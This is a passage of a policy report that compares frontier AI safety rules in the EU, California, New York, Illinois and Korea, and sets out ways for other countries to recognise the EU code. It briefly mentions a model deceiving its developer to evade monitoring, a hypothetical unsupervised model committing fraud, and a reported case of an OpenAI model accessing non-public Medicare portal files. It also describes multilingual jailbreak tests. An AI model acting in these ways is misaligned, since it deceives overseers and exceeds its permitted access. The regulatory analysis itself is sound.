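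South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, covers the most heavily trained systems in a single article, Article 32. It applies above a training computation threshold, which the government has set by decree at 10^26 operations. The operator must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. The article lists no particular risks and does not require publication. Its content requirements are looser than the EU code's, but under both, information goes to a regulator. The ministry sets the detailed method in a notice, so anyone adding a Korean column to a comparison table needs to read that notice as well as the statute. Otherwise, the column could show gaps that the notice fills.

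Existing comparisons save a drafter a great deal of time, but someone still has to check each entry against the law. The best starting point is METR's comparison, updated in July 2026, which covers the EU code and the state laws and cites the relevant section for most of its statements. METR treats New York's law as nearly identical to California's and does not discuss it separately. Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* has a side-by-side chart of the two laws.

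However, the chart omits the words "in detail" from New York's requirement. California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" ten topics, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. Gluck quotes only the change of verb and suggests that the difference may not matter, but a framework just specific enough for California could be too vague for New York. The chart also lists summaries of risks from internal use as something companies must publish. Under SB 53, companies send them confidentially to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the public cannot request them. CSIS gives Illinois's usual deadline for reporting incidents as 15 days, but the act allows 72 hours.

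### Matching headings and different duties

The rows where every text uses the same heading are the most misleading. All four sets of rules require a "framework", but they differ in who sees how much of it. In the EU, the regulator reads everything, and the public may see only a summary or nothing. In California, the public reads a redacted framework, and the law doesn't routinely give the state the full version. New York's regulator may consider requiring companies to submit their frameworks, which would bring the state closer to the EU.

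Companies will inform the regulator if a country copies the EU wording, and the public if it copies California's. A country could also require both at little extra cost to companies, which can prepare a complete document for the regulator and a redacted copy for the public. Governments that lack the staff to read long technical files may benefit more from publication, because outside researchers can do some of the checking.

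Requirements under the same heading can also differ in legal force. In California, a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, according to METR. New York and Illinois allow fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The EU code is voluntary, so the regulator assesses whether the company has met its duties under the AI Act. The state laws make companies' promises enforceable, but this also gives companies a reason to promise less. The EU code limits vagueness by specifying more of what a framework must contain, and New York's requirement for detail may have a similar effect.

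"Risk assessment" is another example. Gluck notes that neither California nor New York explicitly requires particular tests, which leaves open how much testing is enough. METR argues, in its discussion of Illinois, that the assessments are compulsory because a company must publish their results. These readings are compatible because the state laws require a company to assess its models but set no minimum quality for the assessment. Weak testing can itself violate the EU code, which sets standards for how hard testers must try to draw out a model's abilities.

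### What nine frameworks have in common

CSIS compared nine frameworks for governing frontier models: the EU code's safety chapter, the three state laws, California's vetoed SB 1047, bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, the commitments that AI companies signed in Seoul in 2024, and a proposal by Anthropic. It found that the frameworks share the four duties mentioned earlier, which are a safety framework, transparency about it, risk assessment and risk mitigation. They differ on which businesses have duties, which models are covered, which risks matter and how bad the harm must be.

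This finding suggests that drafters can adopt the four shared duties without much fear of isolating their country. It is weaker evidence of a global consensus, because six of the nine texts are American state bills and lawmakers in several states coordinated their work. The texts also agree on transparency only in very broad terms. CSIS describes publication of the framework, at least in redacted or summarised form, as common to all nine, but the EU code requires publication, even of a summary, only when it is necessary to deal with systemic risk.

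The frameworks have less in common beyond those four duties. Most require companies to protect their models from theft, and most protect whistleblowers. California's legislators added an independent evaluation requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it, New York dropped one from RAISE, and Illinois kept one in the form of an audit. SB 1047 included a duty to be able to shut a model down completely, but none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes one. Record-keeping rules also differ. CSIS found that developers must generally retain compliance documents for the life of the model plus five years, compared with ten years under the EU AI Act.

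SB 1047 would also have put duties on the operators of computing clusters, while the EU code and California's current law focus on developers. A country that wanted to regulate data centres as well could not take the wording from the EU code.

### Which developers and models are covered

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it used more than 10^25 computing operations, but the AI Office can exempt a model above that threshold and the Commission can designate one below it. The three American state laws define a frontier model as one that used more than 10^26 operations, and none of them lets an official designate a model below that threshold.

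The states count the operations used in the original training run and in later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. If a company used 7 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 4 × 10^25 to improve it through reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is covered.

A developer's duties depend on its revenue. The framework, the summaries of risk assessments and the reports on internal use are required only of companies that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Smaller companies that train a frontier model must still publish basic facts about it, such as its intended uses and any restrictions, report critical safety incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although CSIS describes SB 53 as covering only the larger companies. These lighter duties may be hard to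 enforce, since the main civil penalties in all three laws apply only to large developers.

The following cases are invented, but they show how the thresholds interact.

| Case | EU | The three states |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 operations, $10 billion revenue | Covered by presumption | Full duties |
| 2 × 10^26 operations, $50 million revenue | Covered by presumption | Lighter duties |
| 3 × 10^25 operations, from a large company that has also trained a bigger model | Covered by presumption | Company covered, this model not |
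| 5 × 10^24 operations, but unusually capable | Covered only if designated | Not covered |

The large company in the third case is a *covered developer*, but its smaller model is not a *covered model*. A company becomes a frontier developer in California once it starts training one model above the threshold, even if it never releases that model. Most of the duties then apply only to its frontier models. The company has to publish a framework, but the framework does not have to cover its smaller models, and the company can release them without the transparency report.

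This gap matters because computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Suppose the company trains the smaller model with better methods, and it becomes more capable than the bigger one. California, New York and Illinois would still not treat it as a frontier model.

The EU's lower threshold would cover this model, and the Commission could designate an equally capable one that used even less computation. A threshold of 10^26 alone could miss some of the most capable models, so a country that wants its rules to reach them has a strong reason to prefer the EU's approach.

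Outsiders cannot easily tell which companies are covered. CSIS used estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 listed three models above 10^26 operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. CSIS concluded that the state laws would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI, but METR also names Google and Anthropic. Epoch AI's estimates exclude models that companies have trained but not released. New York and Illinois will both publish lists of registered large developers, which should settle part of the question from 2027.

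A fixed compute threshold can also become a less accurate guide to risk over time. As computing gets cheaper, smaller companies gradually cross it, and better training methods could let leading companies stay below it. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, abilities that once took 10^26 operations would take only around 10^25 after about two years. The threshold could then cover small developers with inefficient methods and miss more dangerous models trained with better ones.

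The EU has this problem too. In a 2025 statement, available on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *AI Act Documents* page, the chairs who led the code's drafting warned that the 10^25 threshold might soon stop working as intended. They had written the chapter for the few companies whose models match or exceed the most advanced ones. The Commission can correct the threshold by exempting and designating models, if it has the staff and evidence to do so.

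Legislators have tried other ways to cover efficient models. An earlier version of RAISE covered models that were "distilled" from larger ones, or trained on their outputs, if at least $5 million was spent on computing. New York dropped this tier. Michigan's pending bill would cover a model that cost more than $5 million to train if its developer had spent more than $100 million training models in the past year. CSIS reads this as an attempt to cover models like DeepSeek-R1, which reportedly cost about $6 million.

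California instead requires its Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions. The department must consider whether people outside a company can verify whether it is covered, and the different answers from CSIS and METR suggest that this is currently difficult. The department can only make recommendations, so changing the threshold would still require a new law.

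Another option is to keep a computing threshold for identifying developers but apply the duties to each covered developer's most capable models, however much computation their training used. This would close the gap in the third case above without covering any more companies. It would still miss a developer that had never trained a model above the threshold.

### Which risks count

The EU code requires developers to assess the risk of harmful manipulation. This covers, for example, a model that could shift the views of many voters through deceptive conversation. None of the American state laws includes this risk category, so a developer that follows only those laws is not required to assess it.

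The remaining categories are similar but not identical. Both the EU code and the states cover loss of control and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, though for weapons the states specify that the model must provide "expert-level assistance". They differ substantially on cyberattacks. The EU category includes a model that helps human hackers carry out large-scale attacks, while the states' category covers only attacks that a model carries out "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a criminal group directed each step of an attack on a power grid and used a model as a skilled assistant, the risk would fall under the EU category but not the states' category.

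Unlike the EU code's compulsory list, the state laws name conduct by an unsupervised model that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. Suppose a user tells a model to make money by fraud and then leaves it alone. A developer might not treat this as loss of control, because the model is doing what the user wanted. The EU code's wider search for other risks could identify it, but a company that relied only on the four compulsory EU categories might omit it from its US documentation.

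CSIS is right that the EU covers more risks overall, but a government cannot assume that an EU assessment will contain everything an American law requires. The crosswalk needs one row for each way a model could cause harm, with a separate field for the human's role.

### How much harm counts

The state laws define a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk must also be foreseeable and material, and arise through one of the listed kinds of model behaviour. The laws exclude risks from information already publicly accessible in a similar form and from lawful activity of the federal government. The EU sets no such thresholds for systemic risk, which includes serious effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

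The American figure of 50 people mainly determines which risks a company must assess in advance, while the EU's list of serious incidents determines which events it must report afterwards. Comparisons often set the two side by side, as CSIS does when it compares catastrophic impacts. The EU list includes the death of one person, serious harm to the environment and violations of fundamental rights. The states have a separate definition of a reportable incident, which includes a single death or injury if the cause is loss of control over a model or the theft of its parameters. The difference in reporting is therefore smaller than a comparison of 50 deaths with one suggests, although the EU list still covers more kinds of harm and more causes.

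The difference in advance assessment remains large, partly because the states require the damage to come from a single incident. If an unsupervised model defrauded a million people of $2,000 each in separate conversations, the total loss would be $2 billion, but a company could argue that there were a million incidents, each far below the threshold. The EU definition considers whether harm can spread at scale and has no single-incident test. A country worried about many small losses would do better to borrow the EU wording or to state that related events count together.

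## Choosing the legal link to the EU code

A crosswalk shows where a national text and the EU code match, but a match has no legal effect by itself. The national law must also establish whether a company that follows the code has met domestic requirements. Governments can link their rules to the code in several ways, from adopting the whole AI Act to using similar wording and leaving companies to notice the overlap. Closer links generally save developers more work but give the country less control over its own rules. Faveri and colleagues describe a similar dilemma for rule-makers. Distinct rules can improve on existing ones but add to the confusion, while copying existing rules simplifies matters but entrenches them.

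### Adopting the AI Act itself

Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein are outside the EU but take part in its single market through the European Economic Area (EEA) Agreement. EU laws that affect the market enter the agreement through decisions of the EEA Joint Committee, according to the Norwegian Government's *New legal acts incorporated into the EEA Agreement on 5 June*. Once the AI Act is part of the agreement and of national law, a developer should have the same duties in Oslo as in Paris and be able to rely on the code in both.

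None of the three countries had reached that point by early November 2026. Norway first planned for its law to take effect from late summer 2026, according to the Norwegian Government's *Paving the way for safe and innovative use of AI in Norway*. *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter* (Estep, 2026) reported that the government now hopes to present a bill in spring 2027, and that progress depends partly on negotiations with the EU over adaptations for the EEA. On 30 October the government opened a consultation on the 2026 amendments to the Act, but *Europe’s AI Delay Reaches Norway* (Teige, 2026) points out that this does not change any existing Norwegian rules. Lex Mundi's *AI Legislative Guide* describes the Act as not yet formally binding on Liechtenstein, with EEA incorporation pending. Iceland is waiting for the same Joint Committee decision.

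The delay is partly due to the number of acts. The EEA Joint Committee (2026) counted 595 EU acts awaiting incorporation on 8 April 2026. It incorporated 245 between 1 January and 18 May, and at that pace the backlog would take about eleven months to clear even if the EU adopted no new acts.

The AI Act gives the European Commission direct powers over developers of general-purpose models, but the EFTA Surveillance Authority normally supervises the three EEA countries outside the EU. For the EU's regulation on crypto-assets, the Commission proposed to reuse an arrangement from financial services that divides the work between EU supervisors and that authority. A similar division for AI could leave a developer with two supervisors under the same rules.

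Adoption gives up the most control. The three countries have no vote on EU laws, and although they can refuse to incorporate one, the EU can respond by suspending the related part of the agreement. They accept this in exchange for access to the single market. A country elsewhere that copied the whole Act would take on the same rules without that access.

### Referring to the code in national law

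A country can instead adopt only the code, by citing it. A one-sentence provision could require every large developer to carry out the measures in the Safety and Security chapter. This approach, called incorporation by reference, almost eliminates the work of mapping one text onto another, because there is only one text. The developer still has to file its documents with a second regulator and answer that regulator's questions.

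A *static* reference fixes the version, for example the chapter as published on 10 July 2025. Parliament knows what it is approving, but the text can go out of date. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. A law that cited the Act as it stood at the start of that month would still include the Commission's power to give a code general validity, which the EU has since abolished. A static reference to the code alone would still be current, because the code has not changed. Drafters who need only the code's measures should therefore cite only the code.

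With a *dynamic* reference, the law follows whatever version of the code is current. Companies never face two versions at once, but the country hands part of its rule-making to a foreign body. If the next version dropped harmful manipulation from the compulsory risks, developers there would no longer have to address it from that day, without a debate or vote in the country's parliament. A costly new requirement could take effect the same way.

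Automatically adopting future changes to the code is a constitutional problem in countries where only the legislature, or someone it has authorised, may make binding law. The problem is more serious for the code than for a foreign statute, because independent experts drafted the code and the Commission only assessed it as adequate. Australia's Legislation Act 2003 generally prevents regulations from incorporating an outside document as it changes over time, unless the parent statute permits it. Canada's Statutory Instruments Act allows this, but the authority that makes the regulation must ensure that the document is accessible.

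A common compromise is to cite a fixed version of the code and let a minister adopt a later one by order, with a period in which parliament can reject the order. The country then decides for itself whether to adopt each new version, but its law briefly lags behind the EU code.

Both kinds of reference would make mandatory a code written for companies that choose to sign it and work with the AI Office. Many of its measures call for what is "appropriate" or "necessary". Those terms are workable when a regulator and a company are discussing how to improve a safety framework, but they are a weak basis for a fine, since the company can fairly object that it could not have known what the law required. A compulsory code would also be stricter than the EU's own system, which accepts other means of compliance.

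Companies agreed to the 2025 code knowing that signing was optional. If other countries automatically turned each new version into binding law, companies would have more reason to lobby in Brussels for weaker wording or to refuse to sign.

Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 offers a model for linking national law to the EU code. The Act sets binding duties, and the regulator can approve codes of practice on how to meet them, including codes written by others. An employer does not commit an offence merely by departing from an approved code. But if prosecutors prove a relevant departure, the court will find a breach unless the employer shows that it met the duty in some other way. A national AI law could likewise set a short list of duties modelled on Article 55 of the AI Act and approve the EU code as one way to meet them.

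### Copying the code's text

A legislature that doesn't want to cite a foreign document can write the code's measures into its own law, replacing the references to the AI Office and the EU market. Developers save nearly as much as under a static reference, at least at first. The country keeps formal control over the wording, but it needs a new bill or regulation to match each EU revision, and a busy parliament may not get to it for years.

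Copied text can also come to mean something different from the EU original, because national courts will interpret it under national law while the AI Office develops its own reading through guidance and enforcement. Most respondents in the IFAC survey reported the same problem in banking.

### Recognising work done for the EU

The looser options leave national duties in place and change how a company can satisfy them.

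Under an **equivalence clause**, the national law sets its own requirements but treats a company that follows the EU code as having met them. In the earlier cost example with 70 percent carry-over, a clause that accepted the code for every duty would cut the cost of each extra market from 4 units to perhaps 1, for filing and checking. The country accepts the EU's choice of method, but it can decide which duties the clause covers and can withdraw the clause. The clause fails if officials treat signing the code as proof of following it, or if the code leaves out a risk that matters locally.

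If a country accepts **EU documents as evidence**, the company sends the national regulator its EU framework and model report, and the regulator decides whether they satisfy national law. The company doesn't have to rewrite the documents, but it can't be sure the regulator will accept them. The country gives up almost nothing except its preferred format. However, its regulator needs people who can judge a long technical file. Without them, it may approve everything or ask for the same information again in a form it understands.

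SB 53 already does something similar on a small scale. It lets a developer publish the required transparency report as part of a larger document, such as the "system card" that many companies release with a model.

A **mutual recognition** agreement can save work for developers on both sides, but it makes each side depend on the quality of the other's checks. The EU and Australia have had one for certain products since 1999, which lets designated bodies on each side certify goods against the other's requirements. A similar agreement for the EU code would be hard to write now because the AI Office does not certify models, so it has no certificates to exchange. An agreement to recognize evaluation results is more realistic, provided that each side has evaluators the other trusts.

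A government can also align informally, by using the code's headings and definitions without giving the code legal effect. It keeps full control, and developers save work wherever the texts match. SB 53 leaves some room for this because a large developer's framework must describe how the company incorporates international standards and industry-consensus best practices. A company could discuss the EU code there, but that would not excuse it from any Californian duty. Informal alignment usually fails gradually, as each side amends its text without checking the other's.

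### The American recognition clauses

No enacted law appears to recognise the EU code by name. California, New York and Illinois have equivalence clauses for frontier AI, but these recognise only US federal rules. The clauses are the best available templates because they address the same problem of two authorities requiring similar work.

California's clause is in section 22757.13 of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and covers incident reporting. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its reporting requirements are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's. The federal text must also be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, but it need not require reports to California.

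Designation changes a developer's duties only if the developer declares to the Office that it intends to use the federal route. California then deems the developer compliant to the extent that it meets the federal standard, and any failure to meet that standard violates the California law. The arrangement lasts until the developer withdraws its declaration or the Office revokes the designation, which it must do if the federal text no longer qualifies.

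If a federal agency issued guidance asking developers to report serious incidents within ten days, nobody could enforce it directly. But if California designated the guidance and a developer declared that it would follow it, the developer would break state law by reporting on day twelve. The clause gives a voluntary text legal force, but only for companies that have chosen to follow it. A country using the EU code would need the same effect.

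The clause replaces only the duties in its own section, so the developer must still publish its framework and send summaries of risks from internal use to the state. California also could not extend the clause to the EU simply by adding "or foreign". California requires a report when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring and this materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been hurt. The EU code's reporting categories, as METR lists them, mostly concern harm that has happened or a serious cybersecurity breach. An official who took "substantially equivalent" seriously would therefore have trouble designating the code for incidents of deception.

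New York's version also covers incident reporting and leaves designation to the state regulator. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that developers on the federal route must also send copies of their federal filings. This keeps the state regulator informed and creates almost no extra work for the company.

Illinois goes further in that state officials must designate qualifying federal rules, and recognition can cover risk mitigation and independent audits as well as incident reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A federal regime without an audit requirement does not qualify. If Illinois applied the same test to the EU code, the code would probably fail, because it requires independent evaluation of models and an internal audit function but no yearly outside audit of compliance.

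The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444) comes closest to recognising the EU code. The bill does not name the code, but it refers to "safety and security requirements adopted under Article 56" of the AI Act, the article on codes of practice. SB 3444 is separate from SB 315, which became law.

The bill would protect a developer from liability for critical harms, such as the death or serious injury of 100 people, unless the developer caused them intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, the developer would normally have to publish a safety protocol, follow it, and publish a report on the model. It could instead produce a substantially similar protocol and agree to be bound by the EU requirements.

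Because the bill uses the word "agrees", a company could argue that its signature was enough, even if it later neglected the code, while a non-signatory with better safeguards might get no protection. It is also unclear what being bound means for a code that the EU treats as voluntary. The bill doesn't specify whether it refers to the 2025 version or any later one.

The EU route could also reduce what the public sees, since the code requires companies to publish less. A developer that used the bill's other alternative, an agreement with a federal agency, would have to certify this to the state's attorney general and could be penalised for false statements. The bill requires no such certification for the EU route. These flaws are easy to fix, but they matter more here than in California because the reward is protection from liability for mass harm, while California's clause mainly spares a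 company a second report.

### Why product certificates are easier to recognise

Governments have recognised each other's product approvals for decades. The UK and Australia both accept EU approvals, but on different terms.

Manufacturers use the CE mark to declare that a product meets EU requirements. After leaving the EU, the UK created its own UKCA mark and planned to stop accepting the CE mark for most goods, but it later dropped that plan. Under the Product Safety and Metrology etc. (Amendment) Regulations 2024, businesses can keep selling CE-marked products in Great Britain indefinitely in around twenty areas, including toys, machinery and radio equipment. Where EU law requires an outside check, an EU-recognised body must have done it. British authorities can still act against unsafe products, and medical devices have separate rules.

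This is equivalence, since the EU does not accept the UKCA mark in return. The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 lets UK ministers recognise new EU requirements as they appear or stop recognising them.

Australia treats overseas approvals of medical devices as evidence. Its regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, accepts certificates from EU assessment bodies and approvals from several other regulators, including those of the United States, Canada and Japan. These spare the manufacturer much of a second assessment, but the device must still enter the Australian register before anyone can sell it. A local sponsor must apply and take responsibility for the device, and the manufacturer must declare that the device meets Australia's safety principles. The regulator can audit the application, and the sponsor must report problems that arise after the sale.

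These systems would be hard to copy for AI. A certificate usually identifies the product, the standard, the body that checked it and the period of validity, and an official in another country can confirm all of this without repeating the test. A model report under the EU code contains the developer's own argument that the model's risks are acceptable, by criteria the developer chose. The AI Office can challenge this argument, but it issues no approval for another country to recognise.

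The lack of an outside assessor is only part of the difference between the code and CE marking. The UK also accepts CE marks on the many products that manufacturers can assess themselves, including most toys. It can do so because detailed standards limit, for example, how much of a toxic metal may leach out of a toy, and any laboratory can check the result. Nobody has set an equivalent limit for the risk that a model will help someone make a biological weapon.

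A country can recognise some parts of the EU code more safely than others. A second regulator can verify facts such as test results, encryption of model parameters and the existence of a risk committee. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable is a judgement about how much danger a society will tolerate, which a government may reasonably want to make for itself. If European standards bodies eventually produce a harmonised standard for general-purpose AI models with measurable requirements, more of the developer's work will be easy to recognise.

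### A model clause and three developers

For most countries outside the EEA, the best starting point is a short set of national duties and an equivalence clause. This approach avoids giving a foreign body power over national law, leaves the code voluntary, and lets companies reuse the work they do to follow the code. The following clause is for an imaginary country, Tarsia, where sections 5 to 8 of the law require a safety framework, a risk assessment, safeguards and a model report.

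> **Section 12. Recognition of the EU code.** (1) "The code" means the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published on 10 July 2025. The minister may substitute a later version by order, unless parliament rejects the order within 40 days. (2) A developer may declare to the regulator that it will follow the code, or specified measures in it, for a named model. The developer need not have signed the code or offer the model in the EU. (3) The regulator must treat the developer as meeting sections 5 to 8 to the extent that it carries out the corresponding declared measures. (4) For this purpose, the developer must read references to the EU and its market as including Tarsia, and must give the regulator every document that the code requires it to give the AI Office. (5) A developer that fails to carry out a declared measure breaches the corresponding section,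 unless it meets that section in another way. (6) The regulator may reject a developer's conclusion that a risk is acceptable, and must give written reasons.

Subsection (3) uses California's "to the extent" wording, which prevents a company from claiming full credit for partial compliance. Subsection (6) keeps the judgement about acceptable risk in Tarsia but makes the clause less predictable for companies. A government that wanted to offer more certainty could delete that subsection. All other duties in Tarsia's law, including any local additions, would continue to apply.

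A full signatory that sells in the EU already has a framework and model report. It files a declaration, sends Tarsia the same documents, and adds an assessment of effects that the EU work did not cover, such as whether the model is unusually persuasive in Tarsia's language. If it releases the model in Tarsia first, subsection (4) makes the report due by that release rather than by the later EU launch.

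The clause works less well if another country's national security law forces the developer to redact its test results, since Tarsia might then have to recognise a report with its most important pages missing. Subsection (6) offers some protection by letting the regulator refuse a conclusion whose basis it cannot see. Tarsia could also amend the clause to deny recognition to any part of a report that its regulator cannot read.

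A company may decline to sign the code and comply by other means, as Meta does in the EU. A clause limited to signatories would exclude such a company however good its safeguards are. Under subsection (2), it can declare the individual measures it does carry out. If its security and outside evaluations match the code but it estimates risk by a different method, it gets recognition for the first two and must show directly that its method satisfies Tarsia's section on risk assessment.

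The gap analysis that the provider prepared for the AI Office should supply most of the argument for its alternative method. Tarsia's regulator still has to decide whether that method is good enough, which is the most work the clause creates for the regulator. It could ask whether the AI Office has accepted the same method, but the clause does not require it to agree.

**A firm that sells only in Tarsia** has no EU documents, and no European regulator has examined its models. It can still follow the code, perhaps because it plans to enter the EU later. Otherwise it can ignore section 12 and comply with sections 5 to 8, which may be cheaper if those duties are lighter than the code's.

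Tarsia could restrict the clause to companies that the AI Office already supervises, which would reduce its regulator's workload. But only foreign developers would then have a choice of routes, and domestic ones would have good reason to complain. With the clause as drafted, Tarsia's regulator must be able to check a developer's compliance with the code without help from the EU.

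## Deciding which local requirements to add

A recognition clause like Tarsia's lets the government ask for things the EU code does not require. Most such requests sound reasonable on their own, and a ministry that collects suggestions from its health, police and culture departments will soon have dozens. Every addition reduces the work that shared rules save, so each one needs its own justification.

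### Four questions for every proposal

1. Does it answer a risk, or a legal duty, that is specific to the country?
2. Does evidence that developers already produce for the EU cover it?
3. Can it go into a separate annex that leaves the common core untouched?
4. What does it cost the developer, in staff time and in delay?

A proposal that fails the first question can still be a good idea. If a duty would protect people in any country equally well, the government should argue for it in the next version of the EU code, or borrow wording that another legislature has already enacted. Writing its own version would give developers another text to map without giving the public any extra protection.

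A drafter has to read beyond the headings of EU evidence to find out whether it covers a proposed requirement. For example, an EU model report may discuss manipulation at length but contain no test in the country's main language.

A local requirement is an annex if a developer could still submit its EU framework and model report unchanged once the requirement was removed. An extra test in Swahili meets this condition, but a new definition of unacceptable risk does not, because the developer would have to redo the analysis behind both documents.

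Small annexes can add up to a lot of work across many countries. In the earlier example, with 70 percent carry-over, each extra market took 4 units of work, and an annex that takes half a unit raises this to 4.5. If 20 countries each add four such annexes, the annexes alone take the developer 40 units, four times as much as the EU code. Governments can spare developers most of this work by accepting each other's annexes.

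### Languages and cultural settings

Language is the most obvious reason to add a local requirement, but only some risks depend on it. A model usually performs best in the languages that dominate its training data. If it can't help someone grow a pathogen when asked in English, it is unlikely to be able to when asked in Khmer, so English tests of dangerous abilities apply fairly well to other languages. But a model that has learned to refuse a request in English may answer it in another language, so English tests of safeguards may not. Persuasion is also hard to test from abroad, since it depends on local politics and idiom.

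In 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government testing bodies, jointly tested how well the safeguards of two open-weight models hold up across languages. Singapore's institute led the exercise, with participants from Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. They tested the models in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and resistance to jailbreaks. Human annotators and a language model both graded the answers.

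The safeguards held up better in some languages than in others, and the pattern differed between kinds of harm. The automated judge's reliability also varied by language. A country therefore can't just machine-translate an English benchmark and have a model grade the results. The participants recommended culturally appropriate translations and clearer instructions for human graders.

The exercise tested only two open-weight models, and its five categories did not include weapons of mass destruction or loss of control. It is good evidence that regulators should check safeguards in several languages, but much weaker evidence of how large the gaps are in the strongest models now on sale.

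Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority had run a more open-ended exercise in late 2024 with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence. At a workshop, 54 specialists from nine Asian countries tried to draw stereotypes out of four models in English and in their own languages. Several hundred people also took part online. Roughly seven in ten of the successful attempts at the workshop were in a language other than English. That share depends partly on how many attempts people made in each language, so it doesn't show how often the models failed in each one. The faults they were looking for, such as bias about gender or ethnicity, fall outside the EU code's four compulsory risks. A country that worries about these faults may do better to address them through its discrimination or consumer law than through a law about catastrophic harm.

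A language annex limited to safeguards and manipulation does well on all four questions and takes little work. If the joint exercise had spread 6,000 prompts evenly over the nine languages other than English, each would have had about 670. A native speaker who took three minutes to grade each answer would need about 34 hours per model, plus the time to translate the prompts once. Malaysia, Singapore and Brunei could share one set of Malay results, and French tests made for the EU would be a good start for Senegal. The results also matter to countries where nobody speaks the language, because an attacker anywhere can translate a request into whichever language the model's safeguards are weakest in.

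### National infrastructure and public data

Governments often want to add requirements to protect power grids, hospitals and public records. The EU code already requires developers to assess whether a model could enable a large-scale cyberattack. A model that can break into a French hospital's network can probably break into an Australian one, so testing the same ability again would add little unless the country relies on unusual equipment.

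Even in Australia, where an OpenAI model got into non-public files on a portal for Medicare statistics in June 2026, the remedies so far are mostly general. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had added monitoring so that staff can stop training if a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). A control like that protects every country's systems, so Australia has good reason to want it in the common core and would gain nothing by specifying a slightly different one.

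The inquiry also urged the government to immediately review the protections on its own data. The review would cost developers nothing and would also help against human hackers.

That leaves little to put in an annex. A government could give developers a list of public systems that AI agents must not enter during training or testing. Developers could add these to their existing blocks in an afternoon. The list would have to leave out the most sensitive systems, because attackers could use it to find targets.

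### Early access for security agencies

Security agencies have a stronger case for a local requirement of their own. They know about weaknesses in national defences that they cannot describe to a developer or a foreign regulator, so no document written for the AI Office can contain the answers they need. The Australian inquiry proposed letting companies train models in the country only if they give these agencies early access to new models.

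Giving national agencies access to a model before release is separate from the framework and the model report, so it doesn't change the core requirements. The main drawback is delay. Suppose ten countries each want 20 business days with a model, the minimum that the EU code suggests for most evaluations. Testing in turn would delay the release by 200 business days, or about nine months, while testing at the same time would delay it by only 20. A law should therefore let agencies test while the developer runs its own tests, and it should state whether an agency can block a release or only comment on it.

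Under the EU code, as METR summarises it, evaluators may need to see a model's internal activations and written reasoning, and to use versions with minimal safeguards, as far as security allows. Such a version would be attractive to thieves, and each agency that held a copy would be another place to steal it from. Testing on the developer's premises or over a secure connection avoids most of that risk. The law should also specify what the agency tells the developer about the results, since an agency that discovers a new way to break into software may prefer to keep it for its own use.

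If the duty to give Australia's agencies access applied only to companies that train their models in Australia, a company that trained its model in Texas and sold it in Sydney would not have to give them access. A company that disliked the condition could also build its data centre in another country. Applying the duty to any company that offers its model in Australia would close this gap.

Australia is not alone in wanting this sort of power. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report to the UK House of Commons by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in British rules. Countries that trust each other with secret information could divide the tests among their agencies, which would spare developers most of the repeated testing.

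### Independent audits, as Illinois requires them

Illinois's SB 315 requires each large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies as one, whichever is later. METR describes the audit section by section.

The auditor checks whether the developer wrote a safety framework, published it and followed it. The audit also covers the transparency reports on new models, including their summaries of risk assessments. The developer must choose an auditor who understands frontier model safety, works to accepted professional auditing standards and has no financial stake in the company. The fee may not depend on the findings. The developer must give the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, but it can restrict copying, require confidentiality and insist that the auditor read documents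 on the developer's premises.

The report states whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and the reasons for them, recommends corrections and assesses the company's internal controls. It also names the people who did the work and explains their methods and how they handled conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs it. Once the report arrives, the developer has 30 days to make a summary and a redacted version public. It must send the redacted version to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general by the same deadline, and they can ask for more. The developer keeps the full version for as long as the model is deployed and for five years after that.

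This kind of audit does not establish that a model is safe. Suppose a company promises in its framework to pause a release if the model scores above 40 percent on a test of biological knowledge. The auditor can check that the company ran the test, that the score was 35 percent and that nobody altered the result. But the statute does not require the auditor to judge whether 40 percent is a sensible limit, or whether the test measures anything useful. A company with a weak framework would therefore get a clean report if it followed that framework and kept good records.

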